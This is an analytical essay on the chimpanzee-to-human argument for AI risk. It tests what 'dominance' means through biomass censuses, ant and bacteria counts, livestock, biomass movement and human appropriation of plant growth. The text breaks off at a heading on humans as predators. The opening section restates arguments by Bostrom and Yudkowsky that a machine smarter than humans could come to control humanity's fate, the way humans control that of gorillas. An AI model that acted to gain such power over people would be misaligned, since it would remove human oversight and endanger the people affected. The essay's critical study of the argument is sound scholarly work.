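# What Counts as Species Dominance, and Whether Human Dominance Is Mainly Cognitive

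## The argument from chimpanzees to humans and the word "dominance"

Biologists, journalists and philosophers often call humans the dominant species on Earth, but they have no single agreed measure of dominance. The phrase can mean that a species makes up a large share of living matter, strongly affects the plants and animals around it, has changed the planet itself, or controls the lives of other species. A species can rank high on one measure and low on another.

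The wording matters a good deal in a dispute about artificial intelligence (AI). Since at least 2009, writers on AI have treated the difference between chimpanzees and humans as evidence about what machines cleverer than humans could do. Chimpanzees are close relatives of humans, with brains on the same general plan. Yet humans have walked on the Moon, while chimpanzees live wild only in a shrinking part of tropical Africa. Written out in premises, the chimpanzee-to-human argument goes as follows:

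1. Humans and chimpanzees differ little in brain and ancestry.
2. Humans are vastly more dominant than chimpanzees.
3. The difference in cognition explains the difference in dominance.
4. Therefore, small gains in cognition can yield vast power.

The conclusion is that a small gain in intelligence can bring vast power, which is weaker than the claim that every small gain will. A forecast about AI depends on the further assumption that a step up from human intelligence would resemble the earlier step up to human intelligence.

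### How its users state it

In a short essay titled *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) wrote that humanity owes its "dominant position on Earth" to the ingenuity of its brains, not to its muscles or teeth. He repeated the claim in his book of the same name (Bostrom, 2014) and added that, just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas themselves, the fate of humans would depend on a machine that surpassed them in general intelligence.

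Neither passage gives a reason to think the difference in brains is small. Bostrom gave one in a 2015 TED talk, transcribed in Amara's *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*. He compared the physicist Edward Witten with Kanzi, a bonobo who had mastered some 200 word-like symbols. (Bonobos are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are.) He said their brains are "basically the same thing", though one is a little larger and perhaps has a few tricks in the wiring. He argued that the differences cannot be very complicated, because complicated mechanisms take a long time to evolve and only 250,000 generations have passed since the last common ancestor. He concluded that "relatively minor changes" lead from broken-off branches to intercontinental missiles, and that further changes to "the substrate of thinking" could have enormous consequences.

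Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, has used the comparison to answer François Chollet's argument that intelligence cannot explode. Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, had argued that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a surrounding culture, so a better brain alone would not bring proportionately more power. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, Yudkowsky (2017) applied the same reasoning to chimpanzees. They also depend on their surroundings, he argued, but that "didn't stop humans from being much smarter than chimps". He added that the failure of the smartest chimpanzees to build rockets does not show that no human can reach the Moon.

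Used this way, the comparison refutes a claim of impossibility with a single counterexample. The cognitive gap doesn't have to be small for this to work, and in the same reply Yudkowsky treats it as large: "big gaps in cognitive ability correspond to big gaps in pragmatic capability". A reader who accepts all of this accepts premises 2 and 3 but has no reason yet to believe that small gains yield vast power.

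The small gap reappears in a written debate, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, had argued that an AI slightly worse than an extremely powerful one would already transform the world nearly as much. Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but less than 10% of the "environmental impact". Neither percentage was measured. His point was that a mind's machinery affects what it can think, which affects what it changes in the world, so a small difference in the machinery may become a huge difference in the changes.

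*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a review by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives a more guarded version of the argument, which it calls "hominid variation". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual work.) Humans are "vastly more successful in certain ways" than other hominids (the other great apes), though they are separated by little evolutionary time. This suggests that evolution produced a sudden jump in returns, "if not in intelligence itself", and that AI research may do so too. AI Impacts finds the argument weak as it stands.

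### What "differ little" rests on

The human and chimpanzee lines separated about six million years ago, though some estimates are older. Bostrom's 250,000 generations fit that date if a generation lasts 24 years. An adult chimpanzee has a brain of roughly 400 cubic centimetres and an adult human one of roughly 1,350, in bodies of broadly similar weight. The ratio is about 3.4, which Vinding (2020) rounds down to about three in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, an essay critical of the argument, and Yudkowsky rounds up to about four. The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, differs by a similar factor. According to Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence*, a human's would cover four sheets of typing paper if flattened, and a chimpanzee's would cover one. Yudkowsky puts the shared genetic material at 95%. Other counts come closer to 99%, mainly because they leave out stretches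 of DNA that one species has and the other lacks.

Humans did not evolve from chimpanzees. The two species share a common ancestor that was neither, and the chimpanzee line has been evolving for exactly as long as the human one. About twice as many generations therefore separate the living species as Bostrom's figure suggests, because each line has gone through roughly a quarter of a million of its own, and some of the differences between them arose in the chimpanzee line. The argument also uses the living chimpanzee as a stand-in for their extinct common ancestor. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, a forum post about how fast AI will advance, makes this assumption explicit by describing the ape-like ancestors of humans as no more capable than chimpanzees. The assumption is reasonable for brain size, because early hominins such as *Australopithecus* had brains not much larger than a chimpanzee's,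 but it is harder to check for behaviour, because most behaviour leaves no fossils.

Brain volume may not be the right quantity to compare. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) thinks we can learn very little from the fourfold difference. Selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if making an *Australopithecus* brain four times larger were enough to produce a human mind, that change would probably have taken much less time. He infers that most of the difference lies in what he calls algorithms, meaning how the brain processes information.

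Yudkowsky's one conclusion from brain size is that, while hominin brains were growing, extra brain tissue must have improved thinking, and better thinking must have improved survival or reproduction, by enough to outweigh the energy the tissue used. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If better algorithms had let hominins do the same thinking with less tissue, and further thinking had brought little benefit, selection would have favoured smaller brains that used less energy, but hominin brains grew. Yudkowsky concedes that this argument gives no figure for how much cognition a given amount of brain tissue adds.

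So "differ little" fairly describes the time available and perhaps the number of biological changes, but it is doubtful as a description of the minds. Yudkowsky himself says that humans grasp concepts, such as the number thirty-seven, that chimpanzees cannot represent at all. If he is right, a few biological changes produced a wide cognitive gap, and the conclusion should be that small changes in the machinery of thought can yield vast power. Bostrom's talk of a "substrate" is already close to that wording. The distinction matters for machines because an engineer who makes a modest change to a program does not know in advance whether the gain in cognition will be modest.

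### Terms for comparing species

Students of animal behaviour use "dominance" for rank within a group. A dominant male chimpanzee wins contests with other males and tends to get first access to food and mates. The Norwegian zoologist Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe described such an order among hens in the 1920s, and the expression "pecking order" comes from his work. This kind of rank holds between members of one species who meet and remember each other. We can't infer from it how chimpanzees as a species fare against leopards or people. The chimpanzee-to-human argument concerns only dominance between species.

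Comparisons between species can easily go wrong when one side is not a species. Humans are a single species, *Homo sapiens*, while ants are a family of more than 14,000 known species, so comparing a total for ants with a total for humans compares thousands of species with one. Bacteria are one of the broadest divisions of life. Livestock is a category based on use, covering cattle, pigs, chickens and other farmed animals that otherwise have little in common.

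Biomass is the total mass of the living organisms in a group. Researchers report it as wet weight (the living body with its water), dry weight (the body without water) or carbon mass (the carbon alone). As a rule of thumb, water makes up about 70% of an animal and carbon about half of the rest, so 100 tonnes of animals by wet weight come to about 30 tonnes dry and 15 tonnes of carbon. Comparing one group's wet weight with another group's carbon mass therefore gives a ratio that is wrong by a factor of six or seven.

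Some measures of dominance are based on the food a species takes rather than on its bodies. Plants use roughly half the energy they capture from sunlight to keep themselves alive. Net primary production (NPP) is the plant matter they make each year with the remainder. Nearly all other life feeds on NPP, directly or indirectly, so the share one species takes shows how much it leaves for the others.

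On the cognitive side, individual intelligence is what one animal can learn and work out in its own lifetime without inheriting the discoveries of others. Cumulative culture is learned knowledge and technique that builds up over generations beyond what one individual could invent. Chimpanzees have culture, but very little of it seems to accumulate. The psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams writes in *How Culture Makes Us Smarter* that the high point of chimpanzee culture ten thousand years ago was fishing for termites with twigs, and that it still is today. Over the same period, humans went from making stone tools to splitting atoms.

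Some people who make the argument don't separate the intelligence of individuals from that of whole civilisations. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a companion page to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares define intelligence by what it does, which is to predict what will happen and steer events towards some outcome. Anything that does this counts as intelligent, including a chess program and, for the narrow task of pricing shares, the stock market. The definition suits a discussion of machines, which may be nothing like a brain inside. Applied to humans, though, it also covers a whole civilisation, including its libraries and laboratories. It then becomes close to trivial that intelligence explains human dominance, and premise 3 is no longer about the brains of individual humans and chimpanzees. The premise has to be about individual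 intelligence to support a conclusion about better brains.

### Two open questions

Statements of the argument differ on which sense of dominance premise 2 uses. Bostrom's gorillas illustrate control over another species' fate. Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 of the capability to shape the environment, and in 2021 of environmental impact. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum post that restates the argument before questioning it, uses the phrase "humans control the future of life on earth". *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* raises a related complaint about the debate over AI progress, in which the thing that is supposed to jump may be skill at a game, economic output, or the ease with which a machine could dominate the world. If "dominant" means one thing in the evidence and another in the conclusion, the argument rests on an equivocation, and the premises no longer support the conclusion.

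The other question is whether the difference in cognition explains the difference in dominance, as premise 3 claims. Yudkowsky treated this in 2013 as a problem of dividing credit among causes such as numbers, writing, and larger or better brains, where credit given to one cause cannot also go to another. There are many more humans than chimpanzees, and humans communicate far better. He then considered the objection that the causes work only jointly. Chimpanzees who could pass skills directly from brain to brain would probably still not understand linear algebra in a million years, and a single human brain, however good, does not discover and exploit electricity alone.

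The implications of the human case for AI depend on how much each cause contributed to human dominance. If humans owe most of their dominance to the ability to accumulate knowledge, they may have crossed a threshold that no one can cross again, and further improvement in brains need not bring a second gain of the same size. Yudkowsky accepted that hominins had crossed such thresholds but was "extremely skeptical" that all the big ones are in the past.

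## Dominance as mass and numbers: bacteria, ants, livestock and humans

The simplest measure of dominance is quantity, either of living matter or of individuals. One advantage of this measure is that it isn't based on something humans are good at, such as making tools. Biologists have used it to make serious cases for the dominance of bacteria and of ants.

### The case for bacteria and ants

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould (1996), in *Planet of the Bacteria*, wrote that bacteria "are—and always have been—the dominant forms of life on Earth". He thought people miss this because they are used to sizes measured in feet and ages measured in decades. The fossil record begins with bacteria at least 3.5 billion years ago, and they were the only life for about half of the time since then. The *E. coli* in one person's gut outnumber all the people who have ever lived. Bacteria live everywhere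 other organisms do, and they are the only life at temperatures above about 70°C. Gould also doubted that humans could do them much harm. He expected bacteria to carry on much as before even after a nuclear war that destroyed humanity and most large land vertebrates.

Mass was the hard part of Gould's case, because biologists had long assumed that most living matter is wood. He pointed to recent discoveries of bacteria deep underground, including some nearly three kilometres down a borehole in Virginia and others in the basalt of the Columbia River region. The latter seemed to live on hydrogen from a reaction between rock and groundwater. If such bacteria were common throughout the Earth's crust, he argued, all bacteria together might outweigh the rest of life, forests included. He called this unproven but plausible, and thought it would settle the argument.

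The biologist E. O. Wilson made the case for ants. In *Success and Dominance in Ecosystems* (1990), he distinguished success, which is how long a clade (a species and all its descendants) lasts, from dominance, which is the abundance of a clade that controls how biomass and energy are shared out. He and Bert Hölldobler reported in *The Ants* (1990) that ants and termites make up about a third of all animal biomass in the unflooded rainforest of the Amazon, where a hectare of soil holds more than eight million ants. Ants can outweigh large animals outside the tropics too. *Social Insects Dominate Eastern US Temperate Hardwood Forest Macroinvertebrate Communities* gives 4.87 grams of dry mass per square metre for ants in a Florida forest, about 15 times the figure for large mammals, including elephants, in the rainforest of Gabon and twice that for cattle on stocked pasture in Brazil.

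Neither case is based on intelligence. Hölldobler and Wilson attribute the rise of ants to their "highly developed, self-sacrificial colonial existence" in a passage from *Journey to the Ants* quoted by Conversable Economist (2024).

### Weighing all life

Gould had no good global figures to test his suggestion against. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) compiles a census of all living matter from hundreds of earlier studies. It gives mass in gigatonnes (billions of tonnes) of carbon, or Gt C.

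The method differed from group to group but usually started from local samples. For marine bacteria, the researchers started with cell counts from various depths, multiplied the average for each depth range by the volume of water in that range, and multiplied the total number of cells by the carbon in a typical cell. For plants, they could combine national forest surveys with satellite measurements of things like tree height. Where samples were patchy, they looked for a relation between a group's density and a condition known across the globe, such as temperature, and used it to estimate density in places nobody had sampled. When several independent estimates existed, they generally took the geometric mean, which limits the effect of a single very high estimate.

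Bar-On and colleagues estimate human biomass using an assumed average body weight of 50 kg, children included. About 7.5 billion people were alive at the time, which gives 375 million tonnes of wet weight. Carbon is about 15% of that, or 56 million tonnes, which rounds to 0.06 Gt.

| Group | Mass (Gt C) | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 450 | 1.2-fold |
| Bacteria | 70 | 10-fold |
| Fungi | 12 | 3-fold |
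| Archaea (single-celled organisms resembling bacteria) | 7 | 13-fold |
| Protists (mostly single-celled organisms with a nucleus) | 4 | 4-fold |
| Animals | 2 | 5-fold |
| Viruses | 0.2 | 20-fold |
| All life | 550 | 1.7-fold |

Among animals, arthropods (insects, crustaceans, spiders and their relatives) account for about 1.2 Gt, most of it in the sea, and fish account for 0.7 Gt. Livestock account for 0.1 Gt, humans for 0.06 Gt, wild mammals for 0.007 Gt and wild birds for 0.002 Gt. Humans make up about 3% of animal mass and roughly one part in 9,000 of the mass of all living things.

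Each uncertainty is a factor by which to multiply or divide the estimate. The tenfold uncertainty for bacteria means that the true figure probably lies between 7 and 700 Gt, so Gould's suggestion remained possible in 2018. Bar-On and colleagues thought it unlikely and put the probability that plants are the heaviest kingdom at about 90%.

Later work has made it less likely still. *The sizes of life* (Tekwa, Catalano and colleagues, 2023) gives 18.9 Gt C for bacteria underground, 7.4 for those in soil and 1.3 for those in the sea. The total of about 28 Gt is less than half the 2018 figure, though well inside its range. Most of the reduction is in the underground estimate, which made up about 90% of bacterial mass in Bar-On and colleagues' work and was based on very few samples. *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* (Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues,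 2025) uses about 200 Gt of wet weight for bacteria and archaea together, equivalent to some 30 Gt of carbon, which also supports the lower estimate.

The deep bacteria that Gould hoped would settle the matter are also barely active, taking between several months and thousands of years to replace their own mass. Wood is largely inert as well, and stems and trunks make up about 70% of plant mass. Plants still outweigh bacteria if we exclude both the deep bacteria and the stems and trunks, with about 150 Gt of roots and leaves against 9 Gt of bacteria.

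Bacteria probably make up between 5% and 15% of living matter, so Gould's decisive claim looks false. They still outweigh humans by about 500 to 1 on the lower estimate and by more than 1,000 to 1 on the higher one. Measured by mass, humans are nowhere near dominant, and bacteria aren't dominant either.

### Counting the ants

Popular books and articles have often repeated that all the ants in the world weigh as much as all the people. Serendip Studio's *Ant Facts* lists the claim among those it takes from *Journey to the Ants*. Hölldobler and Wilson made the rough count behind it by assuming that 1% of an estimated 10<sup>18</sup> insects on Earth were ants, which gives 10<sup>16</sup>. The insect total came from a researcher who had applied the density of insects in south-eastern England to all the land on Earth.

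Schultheiss and colleagues (2022), in *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth*, built their estimate from samples instead. They used 489 studies, 465 of ants on the ground and 24 of ants in trees. For ants on the ground, they took counts from measured areas of leaf litter, calculated an average density for each biome (tropical moist forest, savanna and so on) and multiplied it by the biome's area. This gave about 3 quadrillion ants (3 × 10<sup>15</sup>). For ants in trees, they used studies in which researchers had blown insecticide into the canopy and collected what fell.

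Most of the ants in both sets of samples were foragers, but most of a colony is in the nest at any time. Based on published studies, Schultheiss and colleagues assumed that foragers make up 22% of a colony, so they multiplied their count of ground and tree ants by 100/22 to get 19.8 quadrillion ants. At 0.62 milligrams of carbon per ant, they contain 12.3 million tonnes of carbon, give or take 3.1 million, which is about a fifth of the human total.

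The true figure could be higher, because the total leaves out ants that live underground, ants in boreal forests, and all larvae and queens. *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance* (Fayle and Klimes, 2022) adds that insecticide released from the ground misses many canopy ants. At one site in Borneo, spraying at every level of the canopy yielded 806 ants per square metre, compared with 40 from ground-based spraying. The paper also notes that the total could be too high, because ant researchers may prefer undisturbed habitats, where ants are more abundant. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023) estimates that soil arthropods have a dry mass of about 200 million tonnes, and that ants make up about 10% of it. This comes to some 10 million tonnes of carbon, close to the figure from Schultheiss and colleagues. By the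 same estimate, termites have four times the total mass of ants.

Ranking by numbers gives quite different results from ranking by mass. There are about 2.5 million ants for every person, although the person outweighs them by five to one. Springtails (tiny wingless relatives of insects) and mites together outnumber ants by several hundred to one, making up about 95% of an estimated 10<sup>19</sup> soil arthropods. Nematode worms are the most numerous animals but contribute only about 1% of animal mass. Ranking by number of individuals is close to ranking by smallness, so numbers alone are a poor measure of dominance.

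### One species against many

Ants comprise more than 15,700 named species and subspecies, so their 12.3 million tonnes of carbon average about 780 tonnes each. Humans, at about 60 million tonnes, outweigh the average ant species by roughly 77,000 to 1. The average ant species has about 1.3 trillion individuals, or about 160 ants for every human.

The average is only a rough guide, because a few ant species are very common and most are rare. Counting subspecies as separate species also lowers it a little, and if as many species remain unnamed as have names, the true average is about half as large. These problems don't change the ranking by mass, because all ants together weigh a fifth as much as humans. A single ant species could outweigh humans only if that total were badly wrong.

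Bacteria are harder to treat this way because biologists disagree about how to divide them into species and have no agreed count. Still, bacteria total 28 Gt of carbon, so with more than about 500 species the average would fall below the human figure, and biologists have named many thousands. Some small groups of bacteria do outweigh humanity. Tekwa and colleagues put the tiny photosynthesising bacteria of the open ocean, including *Prochlorococcus*, at 0.13 Gt, about twice the mass of all people, though that estimate has a tenfold uncertainty.

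Humans, then, rank very high by mass among individual animal species, but Bar-On and colleagues note that a single species of Antarctic krill, a shrimp-like crustacean a few centimetres long, contributes about 0.05 Gt of carbon, similar to the human total. Some plant species must weigh far more. Any tree species that makes up more than one part in 7,500 of plant mass outweighs humanity, and the most common forest trees surely exceed that share.

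The right unit depends on the claim. Wilson's definition concerns clades, so he can fairly add up all ants, even if no single ant species weighs very much. The chimpanzee-to-human argument compares one species with another, so the right comparison is between humans and one species of krill or ant. The familiar totals for "ants" and "bacteria" have little bearing on that argument.

### Livestock and the mass of mammals

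In under two centuries, humans and their domesticated mammals have come to make up the great majority of mammal biomass. Greenspoon and colleagues (2025), in *The global biomass of mammals since 1850*, estimate that wild mammals had a total wet weight of about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly the same as humans and domesticated mammals combined. The wet weight of humans and domesticated mammals has since risen to about 1,100 million tonnes, while that of wild mammals has fallen by more than half. Marine mammals have lost about 70% of their mass. A press release from the Weizmann Institute, where the work was done, gives 70% as the decline for all wild mammals, but the paper's abstract applies that figure only to marine mammals.

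Wild mammals are the least certain part of this comparison. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues estimated in an earlier paper that wild land mammals weigh about 20 million tonnes in total. Critics led by Luca Santini extrapolated from local population densities and reached 55 million tonnes for just 158 species. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) responded in *Reply to Santini et al.* that this method produces population sizes far above the scientific consensus, and that ten species account for about 85% of the critics' total. The dispute matters for conservation but hardly affects the ranking, since humans alone weigh about 430 million tonnes.

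Humans and livestock gained much more mass than wild mammals lost. The combined mass of humans, livestock and wild mammals rose from about 400 million tonnes in the 1850s to well over 1,100 million today. Our World in Data makes the same point over a longer period, with an estimate of 120 million tonnes for all land mammals 100,000 years ago. That estimate is very uncertain, and *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* criticises journalists and campaigners for ignoring the uncertainty in such prehistoric figures. But the true figure would have to be about nine times higher to match the present mass of humans and domesticated mammals.

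More than half of the present mass belongs to animals that humans own. In the 2018 census, livestock outweigh people by more than three to two, and cattle alone weigh about as much as people do. This equal mass does not make cattle as dominant as humans, because cattle do not control their own numbers. Farmers choose which cows to breed, often by artificial insemination, and they choose the feed and the date of slaughter. The size of the world's herd follows the demand for beef, milk and draught animals. Cattle did not bring about this arrangement, whether they gain or lose by it. Crops are a more extreme case, at about 10 Gt of carbon, or more than 160 times the mass of humans.

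A defender of the measure could reasonably count livestock toward the human total, because their mass is a product of human activity. But mass is then no longer an independent measure of dominance, because we must already know that humans control cattle to decide that cattle belong in the human total.

### Mass multiplied by distance

A small change in the measure can reverse a ranking. Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues define the "biomass movement" of a group as its total mass multiplied by the distance its members actively travel in a year. The unit is the gigatonne-kilometre (Gt km), equal to a billion tonnes moved one kilometre.

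Humans together weigh 0.43 Gt and travel an average of about 30 km a day each, including journeys in vehicles. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate total human movement, measured as mass multiplied by distance, at about 4,000 Gt km a year, more than 40 times that of all wild land mammals, birds and land arthropods combined. Bacteria and archaea weigh over 450 times as much as humans but move very little. A bacterium that swam constantly at ten micrometres a second would cover about 300 metres in a year. If all 200 Gt of these organisms did so, their total would be about 60 Gt km. Most are much slower, so the researchers put the real total well below 50 Gt km, which makes human movement at least 80 times as great.

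Motor vehicles explain the size of the human lead. Cars and motorcycles account for about 65% of human movement, aeroplanes for 10% and trains for 5%. But walking alone comes to 600 Gt km, still far more than the bacterial total. Domesticated animals reach about 1,000 Gt km, mostly from beef cattle, so cattle rank high on this measure too.

Humans do not come first on this measure either. Fish move about 30,000 Gt km a year, over seven times the human total. That total excludes the mass of vehicles, however. The world's passenger vehicles move about 40,000 Gt km a year, so including them puts humans above fish. Measurement cannot settle whether a car should count as part of its driver.

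Rosenberg and colleagues do not present movement as a measure of dominance. They say it does not directly measure any ecological process, though it is related to several, such as nutrient transport. It is included here to show how much comparisons between species depend on the quantity chosen. The human figure has also risen about 40-fold since 1850, which implies only about 100 Gt km at a time when people had the same kind of brain as now but most travel was on foot.

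### What mass depends on

An organism needs energy to build and maintain a body, so the mass of a group depends first on how much energy reaches it. *Biomass distribution of sympatric mammals in a European temperate forest* cites a classic estimate that only about 10% of the available energy passes from one level of a food chain to the next, such as from plants to herbivores or from herbivores to predators. This loss is the main reason plants on land far outweigh herbivores, and why large predators are rare.

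How long living matter lasts is just as important. If production is steady, the mass present at any time equals annual production multiplied by the average number of years the matter survives. Land and sea produce roughly equal amounts of plant matter a year, but Bar-On and colleagues find about 470 Gt of living carbon on land and only 6 Gt in the sea. Much of the difference is wood, which can stand for centuries, while the ocean's drifting algae live for days. For the same reason, about 1 Gt of producers in the sea can support 5 Gt of consumers, many of which live for years. On land, producers outweigh consumers.

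None of these factors has much to do with cognition. The heaviest groups, from plants down to protists, have no brains. Among single animal species, krill, cattle and humans each have a biomass of around 0.05 or 0.06 Gt of carbon, although their mental abilities differ greatly.

Premise 2 of the chimpanzee-to-human argument is true if it is about mass. If 250,000 chimpanzees remain in the wild, in line with common estimates, and they average 40 kg, they weigh about 10,000 tonnes in total, and humans outweigh them by roughly 40,000 to 1. But cattle and krill each outweigh chimpanzees by about the same factor, and nobody would attribute either gap to superior intelligence. A gap in mass is therefore weak evidence of a gap in cognition, even when the two occur together. Cognition may still have helped to produce the human figure, since farming takes a good deal of knowledge and has greatly increased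 the food available to people, though krill reached a similar mass by eating plankton.

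## Dominance as effect on the surrounding ecosystem

Krill and humans have about the same total mass, but humans affect far more of the species around them. Ecologists study such effects directly, often by removing a species from a small area and recording what happens to the other species there. They also use "dominant" more narrowly than in everyday speech.

### Dominant species and keystone species

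*Challenges in the Quest for Keystones* (Power, Tilman and colleagues, 1996) defines dominant species as the most abundant species in a community, such as the trees of a forest, the grasses of a prairie and the corals of a reef. These species have large effects because they are so abundant. They supply most of the energy that passes through the community and form the structure in which other organisms live. A more recent definition by Avolio and colleagues (2019), described in *Adapting the concept of functionally dominant species for observational data* (Loiselle, Proulx and Pellerin, 2025), requires a large effect as well as high abundance.

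A keystone species also has a large effect, but one out of proportion to its abundance. The term comes from the ecologist Robert Paine. In the 1960s, he removed the top predator, a purple sea star called *Pisaster ochraceus*, from a stretch of rocky shore on the Pacific coast of Washington State. According to Quanta Magazine's *Ecologists Struggle to Get a Grip on 'Keystone Species'* (2024), the site had 15 species at the start and eight after three years. After ten years, mussels had taken over the shore. The sea stars had been eating the mussels, which otherwise crowd their competitors off the rock.

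Humans make up far too small a share of the world's biomass to be a globally dominant species in the ecologists' sense, but they might still be a keystone species.

### The community importance formula

Power and colleagues express the size of an effect relative to abundance as a number called community importance (CI). For an experiment that removes a species completely, the formula is:

CI = [(tN − tD) / tN] × (1/p)

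Here t is a measurable trait of the community, such as its number of species or its yearly plant growth. Its value is tN in the intact community and tD after the species is removed. The species' abundance before removal is p, usually calculated as its biomass divided by the biomass of all the other species. If p is 0.1 and removing the species reduces the trait by 10%, CI is 1, and the effect is proportional to abundance. CI is negative if the trait rises. Keystone species have a CI far above 1 or far below −1.

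In Paine's experiment, the number of species fell from 15 to 8, so the part in square brackets is 7/15, or 0.47. If we assume for illustration that the sea stars' biomass was 1% of that of everything else on the rocks, CI is about 47. The conclusion hardly depends on the exact share, since CI would still be about 12 if the share were 4%.

The choice of trait matters much more. Paine counted species that live attached to the rock and compete for space on it. But mussel beds shelter more than 300 other species, according to *Revisiting Paine's 1966 sea star removal experiment* (2016), so removing the sea stars raises the diversity of the whole community. If t is the total number of species, the sea star's CI is negative.

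The effect of *Pisaster* also depends on location. It is a keystone species on headlands exposed to the waves, but has little or no effect on the mussels in sheltered places, sometimes only tens of metres away. At one sheltered site, sand buries the mussels from time to time and kills them whether or not there are sea stars.

Dividing by a very small p can make a trivial effect look enormous, so Power and colleagues also require the total effect to be large. They imagine a cold virus that makes wildebeest sneeze. Its effect might be far greater than its tiny biomass would suggest but make no difference to the savanna. A distemper virus that killed lions could have an effect that is both large and disproportionate to its biomass. Power and colleagues set no numerical threshold for either condition, and Loiselle and colleagues note that ecologists still lack one.

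### How much plant growth humans take

The formula needs an effect that we can express as a fraction. For humans, the best-studied candidate is the human appropriation of net primary production (HANPP), which is the sum of two quantities:

- **Harvest:** the plant matter that people and their livestock remove, including crops, timber and grazed grass, along with roots and residues that die in the process.
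- **Growth lost to land conversion:** the yearly growth that natural vegetation would achieve in the present climate, minus the growth of the vegetation that is there now.

The second quantity can be negative, because fertilised and irrigated fields sometimes grow more than the wild vegetation would. Subtracting HANPP from potential growth gives the plant matter left for other species.

*A global land-use data cube 1992–2020* (Matej, Weidinger and colleagues, 2025) combines satellite maps of land cover with national statistics on farming and forestry, and uses a computer model of vegetation to estimate potential growth. It estimates HANPP in 2020 at 11,727 million tonnes of carbon, or 19% of a potential 62,348 million tonnes. The table breaks this down by land use, in millions of tonnes of carbon a year.

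| Land use | Potential growth | Harvest | Growth lost to conversion | HANPP | Share of potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropland | 8,646 | 6,776 | −858 | 5,918 | 68% |
| Grazing land | 23,060 | 1,783 | 1,655 | 3,439 | 15% |
| Forestry | 14,510 | 1,636 | 0 | 1,636 | 11% |
| Built-up land | 881 | 147 | 588 | 734 | 83% |
| Wilderness | 15,251 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| All land | 62,348 | 10,342 | 1,385 | 11,727 | 19% |

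Cropland covers only 12% of the land but accounts for half of HANPP. It grows about 10% more than natural vegetation would, but humans remove so much that less than a third of the natural amount is left for other species. The figures for forestry and built-up land are rougher because Matej and colleagues assume that forestry causes no loss of growth and that humans take five-sixths of the natural amount wherever they build.

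People eat only a small part of this harvest directly. Haberl, Erb and Krausmann (2014), in *Human Appropriation of Net Primary Production*, calculate that in 2000 about two-thirds of the harvested matter went to economic use. Of that, about 60% was animal feed and only 14% was plant food for people.

Many books and articles give a higher figure of about 25%. It comes from *Global human appropriation of net primary production doubled in the 20th century* (Krausmann, Erb and colleagues, 2013), which estimates that HANPP rose from 13% of potential growth in 1910 to 25% (14.8 billion tonnes of carbon) in 2005. We can't conclude that humans have taken less since then, because the methods differ. Krausmann and colleagues counted vegetation burned in fires started by people, a category missing from the newer accounts. Matej and colleagues also use the lower of two estimates of how much cattle eat,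 while several earlier studies used the higher one.

The two studies differ most in their estimates of lost growth. Harvest is just over 10 billion tonnes in both, but Krausmann and colleagues add more than 4 billion tonnes of lost growth, while Matej and colleagues add only 1.4 billion. For cropland alone, the older study estimates a loss of 1.6 billion tonnes in 2005, and the newer one estimates a gain of 0.9 billion in 2020. Better yields could explain some of that change, but the different methods probably explain much of such a large shift in 15 years.

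Changing the definition can change the figure even more. Haberl and colleagues describe a 1986 study by Peter Vitousek and others that gave three estimates for the same period. The human share was 3% when only the plant matter that people and livestock used directly was counted. It rose to 27% with all the growth on cropland and tree plantations, along with land clearing and fires, and to 39% with growth lost through land conversion added. A HANPP percentage cited as evidence of human dominance therefore needs to be accompanied by its definition.

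A loss of plant growth seems to reduce the number of other species. In *Human appropriation of net primary production as driver of change*, Reiter, Plutzar and colleagues (2023) used wilderness areas to estimate how the number of mammal, bird and amphibian species in a 20-kilometre square rises with plant growth. From this, they predicted how many species each used landscape should lose, given how much plant growth humans take there. The predictions correlated with losses reconstructed from habitat maps and national lists of threatened species, at 0.68 for mammals, 0.60 for amphibians and 0.57 for birds. The predicted losses were smaller on average than the reconstructed ones, so taking plant growth is probably only one of the ways humans reduce the number of species.

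### Applying the formula to humans

Let t be the plant growth left each year for other species on land. With humans present, t is 62,348 − 11,727, or 50,621 million tonnes, and without them it would be 62,348 million. The bracketed term is then −0.23. (Its size exceeds 19% because the formula divides by the present amount, not the potential.) Humans contain about 0.06 billion tonnes of carbon and all life on land about 470 billion, so p is about 0.00013 and CI is about −1,800. The total effect is also large, so humans easily meet both conditions for a keystone species.

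The value of CI means little because it depends on which biomass is counted. Most of the 470 billion tonnes is wood, and CI would be about −8 if we compared humans only with other animals. Adding crops and livestock, about 10 billion tonnes together, to the human total would bring CI to about −10.

Other problems arise because Power and colleagues designed the formula for local communities. An ecologist can compare a stretch of shore that has sea stars with one that has none, but has no Earth without people to compare with ours, so tD has to come from a model. Matej and colleagues report that model estimates of potential growth in 2000 range from about 60 to 78 billion tonnes. The global figure also averages over places as different as cropland and wilderness. Trade also puts people and their effect in different communities, because people in one region live on plants that grew in another.

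Premise 2 of the chimpanzee-to-human argument is true on this measure. If a wild chimpanzee eats a kilogram of dry plant matter a day, it consumes about 0.18 tonnes of carbon a year, and 250,000 chimpanzees consume about 0.05 million tonnes. Humans take roughly 250,000 times as much. Most of this gap comes from population size, because there are about 31,000 times as many humans as chimpanzees, while HANPP per person is only about eight times what one chimpanzee eats. An explanation of the gap therefore has to explain why there are so many people.

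### Humans as predators

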